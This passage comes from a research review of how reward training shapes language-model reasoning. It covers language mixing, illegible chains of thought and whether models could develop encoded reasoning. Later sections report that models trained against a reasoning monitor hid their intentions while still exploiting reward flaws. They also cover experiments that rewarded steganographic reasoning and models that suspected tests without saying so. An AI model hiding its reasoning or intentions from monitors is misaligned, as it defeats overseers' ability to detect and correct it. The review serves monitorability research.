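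Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. Most of their models were Qwen2.5 models. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They conclude that current reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve.

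Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. The base model had answered 25 such questions on GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same was true for five of the six AIME questions they could judge. These samples are small, but guessing is an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appears in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

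Their other main argument uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones. They infer that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. This inference is weaker, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 995 of them a probability of 95% and five decisive ones 1%. The perplexity is 1.08, hardly more than the 1.05 it would be without those five. Yet the base model would make all five choices only once in ten billion attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the difference between the two models in this way in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

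In these experiments, distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reward did not. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

### What counts as a new ability

Part of the narrowing may come from how training samples its attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct one, so training seldom has a success to reinforce. Updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even less likely. Zhou's method keeps the model close to its base on these problems and rewards it as usual where correct attempts are plentiful. On a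 set of olympiad problems, this did better than ordinary GRPO with either one attempt or many per problem. The loss of range therefore seems at least partly avoidable, though avoiding it only preserves what the base model could already do.

Other papers claim that reward can expand this range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue's conclusion in its title. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on chains of links suggests why this could matter, since their network learned to follow long chains only if the training problems included enough short ones. *ProRL* attributes such an expansion to longer training.

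The best argument that reward creates new abilities is that it can combine skills the model already has, as the subtitle of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* proposes. Suppose a base model gets each of ten steps right half the time. It completes all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it solves about 12% of such problems within 128 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes all ten in 90% of attempts. With thirty steps, the base model would need about a billion attempts on average to succeed once, while the trained model would succeed in 74% of attempts. Hanna and Corrado's gridworld agent combined two skills it already had, on a small scale.

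The base model gives every text a probability above zero, so a nonzero probability for the thirty-step solution doesn't settle whether it is a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually find every solution, so they specify realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard the thirty-step solution is new, even though the base model could already do each step. The dispute is therefore partly about where to set the limit on attempts and partly about whether actual training runs build such combinations. Yue's team examined runs with models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result.

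The evidence favours the view that reward amplifies backtracking and self-checking rather than creating them. Both appear in base models, and a model that lacks them gains much less from reward until someone supplies them. There is a stronger case that reward creates new long strategies built from these behaviours. If so, a trained model's reasoning may follow a plan that no person wrote, even though each sentence looks familiar.

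### Where a phrase comes from and why it is still there

Reward can make a model use a phrase more often, even if the model first learned it from human text. In the multiplication task, the model learned to write long solutions from the corpus, but that accounts for only their initial 25% share. Reward then raised the share towards 100%.

Gandhi and colleagues observed the same division in a language model. Llama had learned all four habits by imitating Claude's solutions. Reward training then strengthened backtracking and verification, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. Imitation therefore explains why all four habits were present at the start, and reward explains which ones became more common. The outcome also depended on which habits were taught together. When the team taught Llama backtracking and only one of the two habits that had declined, that habit persisted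 through reward training.

Reward can also affect where a phrase appears. A base model may write "wait" after a real mistake or just for dramatic effect, but over many attempts, outcome training should favour the word where rechecking tends to correct the answer. Another paper in the dispute expresses this idea in its title, *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*. A rise in the overall count of "wait" cannot establish this shift, because the count would also rise if the model used the word more often everywhere.

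### An experiment on a single "wait"

Liu and colleagues compared attempts that had already diverged before the reflection began. A cleaner test would adapt Bogdan and colleagues' method for whole sentences and start every continuation from the same unfinished attempt, at a point where the model is about to write "wait". One set of continuations would keep the word. In another, the program would block it and close substitutes such as "hold on", and the model would write its next choice. Any systematic difference in the answers must then come from the word and what follows it. About 200 continuations of each kind would be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. A third set, with "Okay" in place of "wait", would test whether any interruption works just as well.

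The test is more informative if the experimenter knows whether the text so far contains an error, for instance by planting one, such as changing a running total from 8599 to 8699. If "wait" redirects the computation, the model should correct the planted error more often with the word than without it. If "wait" only looks like doubt, the model will repeat its earlier steps and give the same answers at the same rates in every set. Planting an error also tests whether the model uses "wait" in the right places. If it does, the word should become more probable just after the error.

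The experimenter could separate amplification from something new by repeating the test on the base model and on versions saved during reward training, using the same unfinished attempts each time. If reward only amplifies, "wait" should become more probable while its effect on the answer stays about the same. If the probability rises mainly after errors, reward has improved where the model writes the word. If "wait" leads to no corrections in the base model but does lead to them later in training, reward has changed what the model does after writing it. It would help to distinguish these last two cases if the base model chose where to write "wait" and the trained model continued from there, or the reverse.

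Blocking one "wait" may change little if the model can write the word again two sentences later. The experimenter would therefore also need continuations with the word blocked throughout.

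## Language mixing and the drift away from readable text

Some reasoning models switch languages in the middle of a solution or write passages that nobody can follow. A reward can also make a model write phrases like "Wait, let me check" more often, but those are still ordinary English.

### Two languages in one solution

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek attributed this to the base model's training data, which contained a lot of text in both languages. An outcome reward does not penalize mixing them.

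For R1, DeepSeek therefore added the language-consistency reward mentioned earlier:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language-consistency reward to measure how the reward affected performance. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward and stayed consistent with it. With the reward, scores were about the same in maths and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable text.

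Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured language mixing across the training stages of two model families. The base Qwen2.5-32B model mixed languages on 14.8% of maths problems given in Chinese, and the version trained to follow instructions did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model in the same family, was trained on outcome rewards and mixed languages on 77.4%. Nearly all the switching was from Chinese into English. The same model mixed languages on only 0.6% of problems given in English.

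The DeepSeek family fits less well, since R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, despite R1's language reward. Li and colleagues suspect this result comes from their test setup, which always picked the most probable token. Their best evidence that reward increases mixing comes from checkpoints of a third model. Mixing rose as training continued, and among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages tended to be right more often, so GRPO would have given them higher advantages on average.

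To test whether mixing helps, the team blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the model did better without English on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. It had probably seen many such questions in Chinese during pretraining, yet it still switched to English when allowed, so language mixing can persist on problems where it lowers accuracy if it helps on average.

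Some of the benefit may come from particular words. "Undefined" is a single token, for instance, while each of the two usual Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. The language of a whole solution can also matter. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested distilled R1 models on logic puzzles in six languages. Forcing the models to reason about the Hindi puzzles in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. The models mixed languages more on harder puzzles, but mostly answered in the language of the question.

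Language mixing can also help models trained without a reward. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models that learned by imitation to reason in English while keeping names and key terms in Korean. In most cases, they did better than models that reasoned in only one of the two languages.

### The vocabulary of o3

A bilingual reader can follow mixed-language reasoning, but some text written by o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, is much stranger. One sample reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few of these words more than ten times. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025) doubts that such a passage could help the model reason.

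These words are common in o3's reasoning. On hard science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. At that ratio, a word that appears once per million words on the web would make up 6% of o3's reasoning.

Other words stayed readable but changed meaning. OpenAI reports that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent during reinforcement learning and increasingly referred to whatever was overseeing or scoring the model. Researchers found these shifts only after a lot of manual reading, because the sentences looked fairly normal.

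Outcome rewards may be less responsible for the repeated words than for the shifts in meaning. A researcher who studied a version of o3 from before its safety training reports that it already used terms in unusual ways but produced long repetitions far less often. He attributes the increase to the safety training, which included training the model to imitate selected reasoning text. If he is right, o3's most quoted passages are poor evidence of what an outcome reward does by itself.

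### A test of 14 models

To test how common unreadable reasoning is, one researcher gave 14 models the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, a large Qwen3 model and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. He divided the reasoning into sections of about 5,000 characters and had each graded for how hard it was to read.

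All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to readable language for the answer. The reasoning usually began clearly and got worse. On a chemistry question, R1 started in plain English but later wrote "the benz Sibelius" instead of "benzyne", the name of a molecule.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote such text, and the researcher took this as a sign that reinforcement learning causes it. But DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from V3-Base, a version without V3's later training on readable conversations. Li and colleagues found that V3-Base often rambled, so some of the difference between V3 and the R1 models may come from the training that made V3 more readable.

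He then tested whether QwQ needed its illegible reasoning by cutting off each chain of reasoning where it became hard to read and making the model answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%, which he also describes as a 36% increase in wrong answers. Both figures fit if accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points, from roughly 68% to 32%.

He also sampled QwQ 100 times on each question to check whether legible attempts were more often correct. They did better than illegible ones on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

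These results can both hold because they come from different comparisons. Cutting off the text removes everything the model would have written from that point on, including any calculations a reader could still pick out. Resampling compares completed attempts. Suppose QwQ succeeds 68% of the time when it finishes its reasoning, whether or not the second half is readable, and 32% of the time when it has to stop halfway. Cutting the text then lowers the success rate by 36 percentage points, even though legibility and success are uncorrelated. In that case, the model benefits from continuing to reason but gains nothing from doing so illegibly.

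A fairer test would also cut off legible attempts at the same points. If their accuracy fell as much, the loss would come from stopping early. If it fell less, the illegible passages would seem to contain something the model needs.

Even the near-zero correlation leaves some doubt about whether the illegible text helps. The model wrote more of it on harder questions, even allowing for length, and may also write more when an attempt at an easier question is going badly. The illegible text could then help some of those attempts succeed without raising their success rate above that of the rest, just as useful reflection can appear useless when a model reflects mainly after mistakes.

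People also disagree about whether the illegible text came from R1 itself or from how outside companies ran it. One critic had used R1 extensively and usually found its reasoning readable, but had seen random-looking words from badly configured servers. The researcher replied that he had found illegible text fairly consistently at the providers that ran the model at full precision, and that lower-temperature sampling reduced it. He also observed that the answers stayed readable, which is some evidence against a faulty server, since that should spoil answers too. But the answers were short, and even the reasoning was usually readable at the start.

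### Producing nonsense on purpose

Sampling temperature can be changed deliberately, so it offers a way to test what causes unreadable text. If a model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 1,000 odd ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the program picks an odd token 32% of the time. At 0.7, it picks one less than 0.01% of the time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at a temperature of 1 but used 0.7 in the last round of reinforcement learning for R1, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at that stage.

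In experiments published in 2026, a small team trained two distilled R1 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems using GRPO to try to make them drift away from readable text. On GSM8K, the smaller model wrote more and more nonsense when trained at a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for uncertain choices, while its accuracy held steady or improved. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, it wrote little or no nonsense.

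When trained on a larger set of problems at a temperature of 1.5, the same model began writing nonsense even without the bonus. It still wrote some when sampled afterwards at a temperature of 1. Training had made some of the odd tokens more probable, so the high temperature no longer accounted for all of them.

The steps needed for the answer remained readable between the stray words, and the team concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense. This is a plausible result of training, since a model that can continue its calculation when the sampling program keeps inserting odd tokens will earn more reward. When asked, the model couldn't explain the odd words.

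The team suggested training two copies of a base model to imitate the reasoning, one with the nonsense left in and one with it removed. If the nonsense helps, the copy that learns to write it should score higher. The team did not measure the effect of deleting the nonsense, and that test would have had the same problem with unfamiliar text as the loan task.

The same team tried to get compressed but useful reasoning by penalizing responses that missed a target length. With a target of 50 tokens, the larger model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to reach exactly 50. When they gradually reduced the target instead, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text remained generally readable. They also reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from the reference model. The model often solved the problem in plain language and then added hundreds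 of tokens of repeated punctuation.

### Four explanations for the drift

The odd text may help the model, or it may remain simply because nothing in the reward holds the text to ordinary language. It may also begin as an accident that shared credit preserves because it appeared in a successful attempt, or come from high sampling temperatures and unstable training. These explanations make different predictions:

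| Explanation | If the odd text is removed | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the model | Accuracy falls clearly | It is more common in successful attempts |
| Nothing holds the text to ordinary language | No definite prediction | A reward for readable text restores it at little cost |
| Shared credit preserves accidents | Accuracy hardly changes | Different words spread in different training runs |
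| Sampling or instability produces it | Accuracy hardly changes | It varies with temperature and also affects answers |

Language mixing fits fairly well with the idea that the text is useful. In Li's experiments, blocking it lowered accuracy on one set of problems, and attempts that mixed languages did better during training. The evidence that nonsense is useful is much weaker, since QwQ did about equally well with and without it.

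Meaningless text might still help a model reason. 1a3orn suggests that filler could push old reasoning further back in the text and help the model abandon an unproductive approach. In one o3 sample, a long run of repeated words ends with "Ok I'm going insane", after which the model returns to the question. The model is at least as likely to have fallen into a loop by accident and then escaped. Replacing the repeated words with equally long ordinary filler would test whether the words themselves matter.

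Drift can continue because nothing pushes the model towards ordinary language. R1-Zero's training did include a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement, so it could slow a gradual drift but not pull the model back to the base model's language. The lack of pressure still doesn't explain why a model writes "marinade" in particular.

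Such words could arise by accident. In a passage quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, Meta reports that gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in the training of CWM, its open coding model. Later it could increase again when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This is what we would expect from shared credit, and it happened especially on longer software tasks, where many tokens could share the credit for a success.

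In the 2026 experiments, "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the choice of words was not pure accident. The original model may have given these tokens slightly higher probabilities than other odd ones, so sampling at a high temperature kept producing them.

A combination of these explanations best fits the evidence on nonsense. Sampling produces some odd tokens, shared credit reinforces those in successful attempts, and the reward doesn't discourage them as long as the model can still reach the answer. A model can learn to rely on a word it writes regularly, so some of these tokens may become useful later, but none of these experiments has shown this.

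### Text that only looks like a new language

Some strange reasoning text may be ordinary human shorthand that is easily mistaken for a new language. For example, on long puzzles about the order of events, DeepSeek V3.2, a later model trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, begins in full sentences but later drops verbs and spaces. It also shortens the animal names in the puzzles, such as "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

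These abbreviations don't save tokens, which suggests that the length penalty did not teach the model an efficient code. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One abbreviated passage used 92 tokens, and the same passage with full words used 89. The abbreviations save only letters, which helps a person writing by hand but not a model generating tokens.

Another model's stray Chinese contained a typing error, with one character replaced by another that is also pronounced *dào*. This is an easy mistake to make when typing Chinese by sound on an English keyboard. The model does not type, so it almost certainly learned the error from human text.

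Critics reply that this argument explains only some of the evidence. Human notes do not account for o3's loops of "illusions" and "overshadow", or the changed meaning of "scoreboard". They add that a person's hurried notes can be nearly unreadable to anyone else, so text can become hard to read without becoming a new language. Even if the abbreviations came from people's notes, the model may still use them because they appeared in successful attempts that avoided the length penalty.

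### Why Claude stayed readable

The six Claude models in the GPQA test show that strong reasoning can be legible. Some researchers think their reasoning is readable because training affected it directly. They say Anthropic rewarded the reasoning of earlier models and then, before reinforcement learning, trained later models to imitate text from the earlier ones. For several recent models, the reward system also accidentally received some of the reasoning. If these researchers are right, the Claude models provide little evidence about what happens when a reward depends only on the answer.

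Others think that a model that starts with clear reasoning may keep it, because reward may not push the model to change reasoning that already works. They add that many open models are much more readable than o3, including some that are more capable. But developers rarely disclose everything they did to the reasoning text, so these models can't settle the dispute. And if o3's safety training did increase its repetitions, then training on the reasoning doesn't always make it clearer.

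A cleaner comparison would train several copies of one model on the same readable text, then reward only some of them for readability. DeepSeek's test of its language reward comes closest, but the reward measured only which language the words were in, so English nonsense would have received full marks.

### What unreadable text reveals about a token's role

If a model writes "overshadow" thousands of times as often as people do, that frequency must depend on something that happened after pretraining. More pretraining would pull the word back to its rate in human text, as with "check" in the toy example.

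Reasoning text can drift away from what people normally write without becoming more useful. Blocking English in a Chinese solution can lower accuracy, so some of those English words contribute to the answer. In the reversed-KL experiment, the repeated punctuation came after the model had already solved the problem, and it spread because the model was rewarded for being different. Of these two examples, only the English words have a measured effect on solving the problem.

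## What encoded reasoning is and what pushes towards it

In encoded reasoning, the model would need the text to reach its answer, but a reader would miss what the text contributed. English words in a Chinese solution don't fit this description because a bilingual reader can follow them, and neither does the repeated punctuation in the reversed-KL experiment, which contains nothing to follow.

### Three conditions

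Reasoning tokens are encoded if they meet three conditions:

1. They are load-bearing, so removing or altering them would change the answer.
2. The model uses information in them. A different intermediate result would have led to different tokens, and the later steps depend on which tokens are there.
3. A competent reader would not recover that information from the words.

A competent reader knows the subject and the languages used, has seen the question, and takes time over the text. Algebra, for example, isn't encoded just because a small child can't read it. A text still counts as encoded if someone can decipher it only by running thousands of experiments on the model, because the reader couldn't get its meaning from the words alone.

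The shifted Catalan sequence meets all three conditions. The function needs its numbers and uses their values, while an ordinary reader would think they were wrong. Several other things are easy to confuse with encoding:

| Kind | Harmless example | Why it is not encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Random characters between two steps of a savings problem | The answer doesn't seem to depend on them |
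| Private shorthand | "Dg" for "Dog" in a puzzle about animals | A reader can work out the meaning |
| Filler | A row of dots before the answer | The dots are the same whatever the network has computed |
| Omission | Praise for a restaurant's menu, when the model picked the restaurant because it was nearest | The text contains nothing about distance |
| Unwritten computation | "8599" with no carried digits | The carried digits are nowhere in the text |

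The gibberish example comes from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. A distilled model calculates that someone has to save another $560, outputs a string of characters from many scripts, and then correctly divides 560 by her weekly earnings of $80.

An explanation with an omission gives some reasons but leaves out one that mattered. Unwritten computation happens inside every forward pass, and most of it never appears in any text. In both cases, the missing information isn't in the tokens.

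Strange text can help a model without being encoded. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the study of 14 models described earlier, lists hidden codes, vestigial tokens and side effects of training as possible explanations for its results. Accuracy fell when its author cut off QwQ's illegible text, but that experiment tested only the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the tokens and seeing whether the later steps change to match.

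### From an indifferent reward to a private code

The argument that outcome rewards lead to encoded reasoning has three premises: the reward does not depend on whether a person can read the reasoning, some denser or private code would work better than ordinary language, and training can find that code.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, supports the first premise. It compares reasoning tokens to a network's activations, because outcome training shapes both only by how they contribute to a rewarded answer. Earlier methods trained models almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. The paper warns that much more outcome training might therefore weaken models' tendency to write readable text.

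But a reward that doesn't depend on readability doesn't push a model away from readable language either. The same paper argues that pretraining gives models a strong habit of using words much as people do. That habit may persist, just as the useless "check" stayed at 70% when the reward pushed it neither up nor down. Training on the answers may also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The paper lists this as a risk, since a model that learns to please people in its answers may start writing reasoning that looks good. The shared parameters could also help keep the reasoning in plain language.

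Arithmetic gives the second premise some support. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity below 0.8 for recent models, so a token of ordinary text carries less than about 1.2 bits on average, if the company used natural logarithms. In principle, a code that used the full capacity could fit the information from about 14 ordinary tokens into one.

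However, a model may not be able to use that much capacity. Denser tokens also wouldn't reduce the number of passes that a long calculation needs. Ordinary language is redundant, which gives a model a chance to catch its mistakes. Without redundancy, one badly sampled token would produce a different valid message, and nothing in the message would reveal the error.

The observed cases also don't show that unreadable text works better. QwQ was about as accurate in legible attempts as in illegible ones, and DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations took slightly more tokens than the full words. These results don't rule out an advantage for larger models or for codes that no model has yet tried.

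The third premise faces a problem of coordination. A code works only if the model writes a result in it and also interprets it correctly in later passes. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it records an intermediate result in ordinary words. With a new code, it would be right 95% of the time if it interpreted the code correctly, and otherwise it would have to guess between two answers. If it interprets the code correctly with probability $b$, its success rate with the code is

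$$0.95b + 0.5(1-b) = 0.5 + 0.45b$$

This exceeds 90% only when $b$ is above 0.89. Below that, outcome training makes the code rarer, so the model gets less practice interpreting it. A code that would be better once established may therefore never become established.

A model can avoid this problem if it already knows how to read the new form. For example, pretraining teaches it many abbreviations and several languages, so $b$ may be high from the start. But people use those forms too, so a competent reader can usually understand them. The codes that training can find most easily are therefore the least likely to meet the third condition.

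Gradual change is a more plausible route to real encoding. A word's meaning can shift slightly and stay close enough to its old use for the model to interpret it, and many small shifts could add up. The changed uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning may have arisen this way. Researchers eventually worked out what these words meant by reading a lot of text, so the words are at most a borderline case of encoding.

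### Charges for length

Developers often add other terms to the outcome reward, and some of these change the argument. A charge for length can take the form

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer is correct}\} - \lambda T$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\lambda$ is the charge for each one. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, a model that shortens its reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500 gains 0.05. The shorter version earns more as long as it costs less than five percentage points of accuracy.

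A model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out restatements, doing more computation in each forward pass, or putting more information into each token. Only the last can produce encoded reasoning, and a reader may still be able to understand the result, as with shorthand. Leaving out restatements is probably the easiest, because the model doesn't have to learn a new way of writing or calculating.

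*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a length penalty might make a model skip important reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that limits on time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less. Both describe reasoning that is missing from the text, either because the model omitted it or because it did the computation without writing it down.

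The previous section's experiments with target lengths also produced no useful code, but the models were small, and a larger one might compress its reasoning more successfully.

### Grading the reasoning text

A reward that depends on the reasoning text itself can push a model away from ordinary wording much more directly. In the example above, suppose a grader deducts 0.5 whenever the model records its result in ordinary words. Attempts that use ordinary words now earn 0.4 on average, while attempts that use the new code earn at least 0.5, even if the model never interprets the code correctly. The reward therefore favours the code from the first time the model happens to write it, and the model gets practice using it. But the reward would also favour meaningless text followed by a guess, so the grader may make the model worse at the task without teaching it to use the code.

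*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports what happens when the reward depends partly on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A small amount of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they hid their intentions in their reasoning and still exploited flaws in the reward at a significant rate. A model can hide an intention just by leaving it out, so this result doesn't establish that the models encoded their reasoning.

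In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Alignment Risk Update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, Anthropic had used filters with access to the reasoning to select some of the examples that Mythos Preview learned to imitate.

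Access to the reasoning doesn't always mean the reasoning changed the score. A program that looked only for the final answer would have ignored the rest of the text. But in some affected episodes, the reward came from preference models, which are trained to predict what people like and could have responded to the style or content of the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, though it considers it plausible that there was some effect on opaque reasoning or secret-keeping.

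Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats this as part of a pattern. It lists another error that affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and an earlier exposure involving Claude Opus 4. So researchers can't treat these models as examples of pure outcome training, whether or not their reasoning is readable.

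### Attempts to train encoded reasoning

Some researchers have rewarded small models for encoding their reasoning, to find out whether such models can learn to do it. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) The tasks required the model to write intermediate steps, and the reward combined a score for the correct answer with a penalty for wording that those steps normally relied on. The prompt did not ask the model to encode its reasoning.

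On one task, the model learned to replace some of the words its reasoning depended on with new symbols. Only one of three runs with the final settings solved the task while avoiding the penalty. When the researchers forced one trained model to begin with an incorrect symbol, its accuracy fell from 98% to between 50% and 56%, about the same as guessing. The model seemed to continue as if the incorrect symbol were correct, which is good evidence for the first two conditions.

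It is less clear that the symbols met the third condition. One commenter suggested that some of them were simple abbreviations, which the same model might have understood if asked to monitor the text. On two other tasks, the model switched to wording a person could still follow.

Finding a code seems to have been harder for the model than using one. Its score often stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply. When the researchers described a suitable replacement in the prompt, the model learned quickly and consistently. Adding ready-made solutions to the training batches also sped up learning. The researchers had already tried to make discovery easier by introducing the penalty gradually and encouraging varied output.

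*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), which used these results, reports that the penalty changed the strings in the reasoning but not the model's underlying method, and that models can generalize an encoding. These findings show that grading the text can produce encoded reasoning in a simple setting, but not that an outcome reward alone would do so.

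*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* tried to produce something more general. Its author gave a base model ordinary maths problems and rewarded it for reasoning that was hard to read. The text did not have to look innocent. In one run, the reward for a correctly formatted response was

$$R = 0.5 + I(1+C)$$

where $I$ is an illegibility rating from 0 to 1, made by another language model, and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A fully readable solution earned 0.5, fully illegible text with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and fully illegible text with a correct answer earned 2.5. The model therefore had a strong incentive to become illegible, and then a further incentive to make its illegible text useful.

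The model never learned to combine unreadable reasoning with high accuracy. The longest run lasted about 4,000 steps, with roughly four million attempts and a billion tokens. Some runs settled on readable, correct reasoning, while others settled on nonsense and stayed far less accurate. In the run with this reward, the nonsense was very similar across problems, so it could hardly have stored results specific to each one. With a weaker judge of legibility, the model learned to exploit the judge instead.

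The author warns that the model was weak, the training was small by industry standards, and he did not try every reasonable setting. One commenter guessed that the model was between 10 and 1,000 times too small to develop useful illegible reasoning. Still, both projects rewarded encoding directly, which a plain outcome reward does not, so their difficulties make it less likely that small models often develop codes by accident.

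A more capable model might instead adopt a code deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring for AI safety. Poor control should make deliberate adoption harder, but a code that arose through gradual changes in meaning would not require such control.

### Reasoning that becomes easier to monitor

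Some evidence suggests that reward training can make reasoning more informative. One measure of this is monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can predict a fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and did not fall much afterwards. OpenAI cautions that it tracked only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

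Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied the same question in two smaller models that had already learned to write long reasoning. They trained the models with GRPO and rewarded only accuracy and format. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and asked another model to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies two rates:

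$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

If the monitor detects 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and correctly clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. The average changes depended on the training problems:

| Training problems | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
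| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best result from the first 300 steps, so random variation probably accounts for some of the gain, but the differences between types of problem are still informative. Training on science problems even made one model's reasoning harder to monitor on programming questions. Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance, and allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes reduced the gain. This last result complicates the concern about length limits, because longer reasoning isn't always more informative.

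Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the question. They found no sign that the models had begun to rely more on their reasoning. The text became more informative about the hints, but the tokens that carried the calculation may not have become clearer.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for encoding more directly. It replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase that kept the meaning a reader would understand but changed the wording, then checked whether the model could still solve the problems. If the model had relied on a private meaning in the original words, its performance should have fallen, but it did not. Anthropic concludes that, on maths problems, the model does not use its reasoning text in ways people can't read. The test is weak evidence about other kinds of task, and an average result could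 miss rare encoding.

By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser, more reliant on jargon, and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Such reasoning is less legible, but it isn't encoded if a specialist can still understand the jargon, though readers can more easily miss something in denser text.

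The same system card reports that Mythos 5 often recognizes that it is being graded but doesn't always write this down. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers studying Mythos Preview's internal states found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning this in its reasoning. These are examples of unwritten computation, because the evidence comes from inside the network and nothing suggests that the written reasoning encodes the suspicion. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably can't reason about it in more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

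## Whether reward-selected tokens are still predictions

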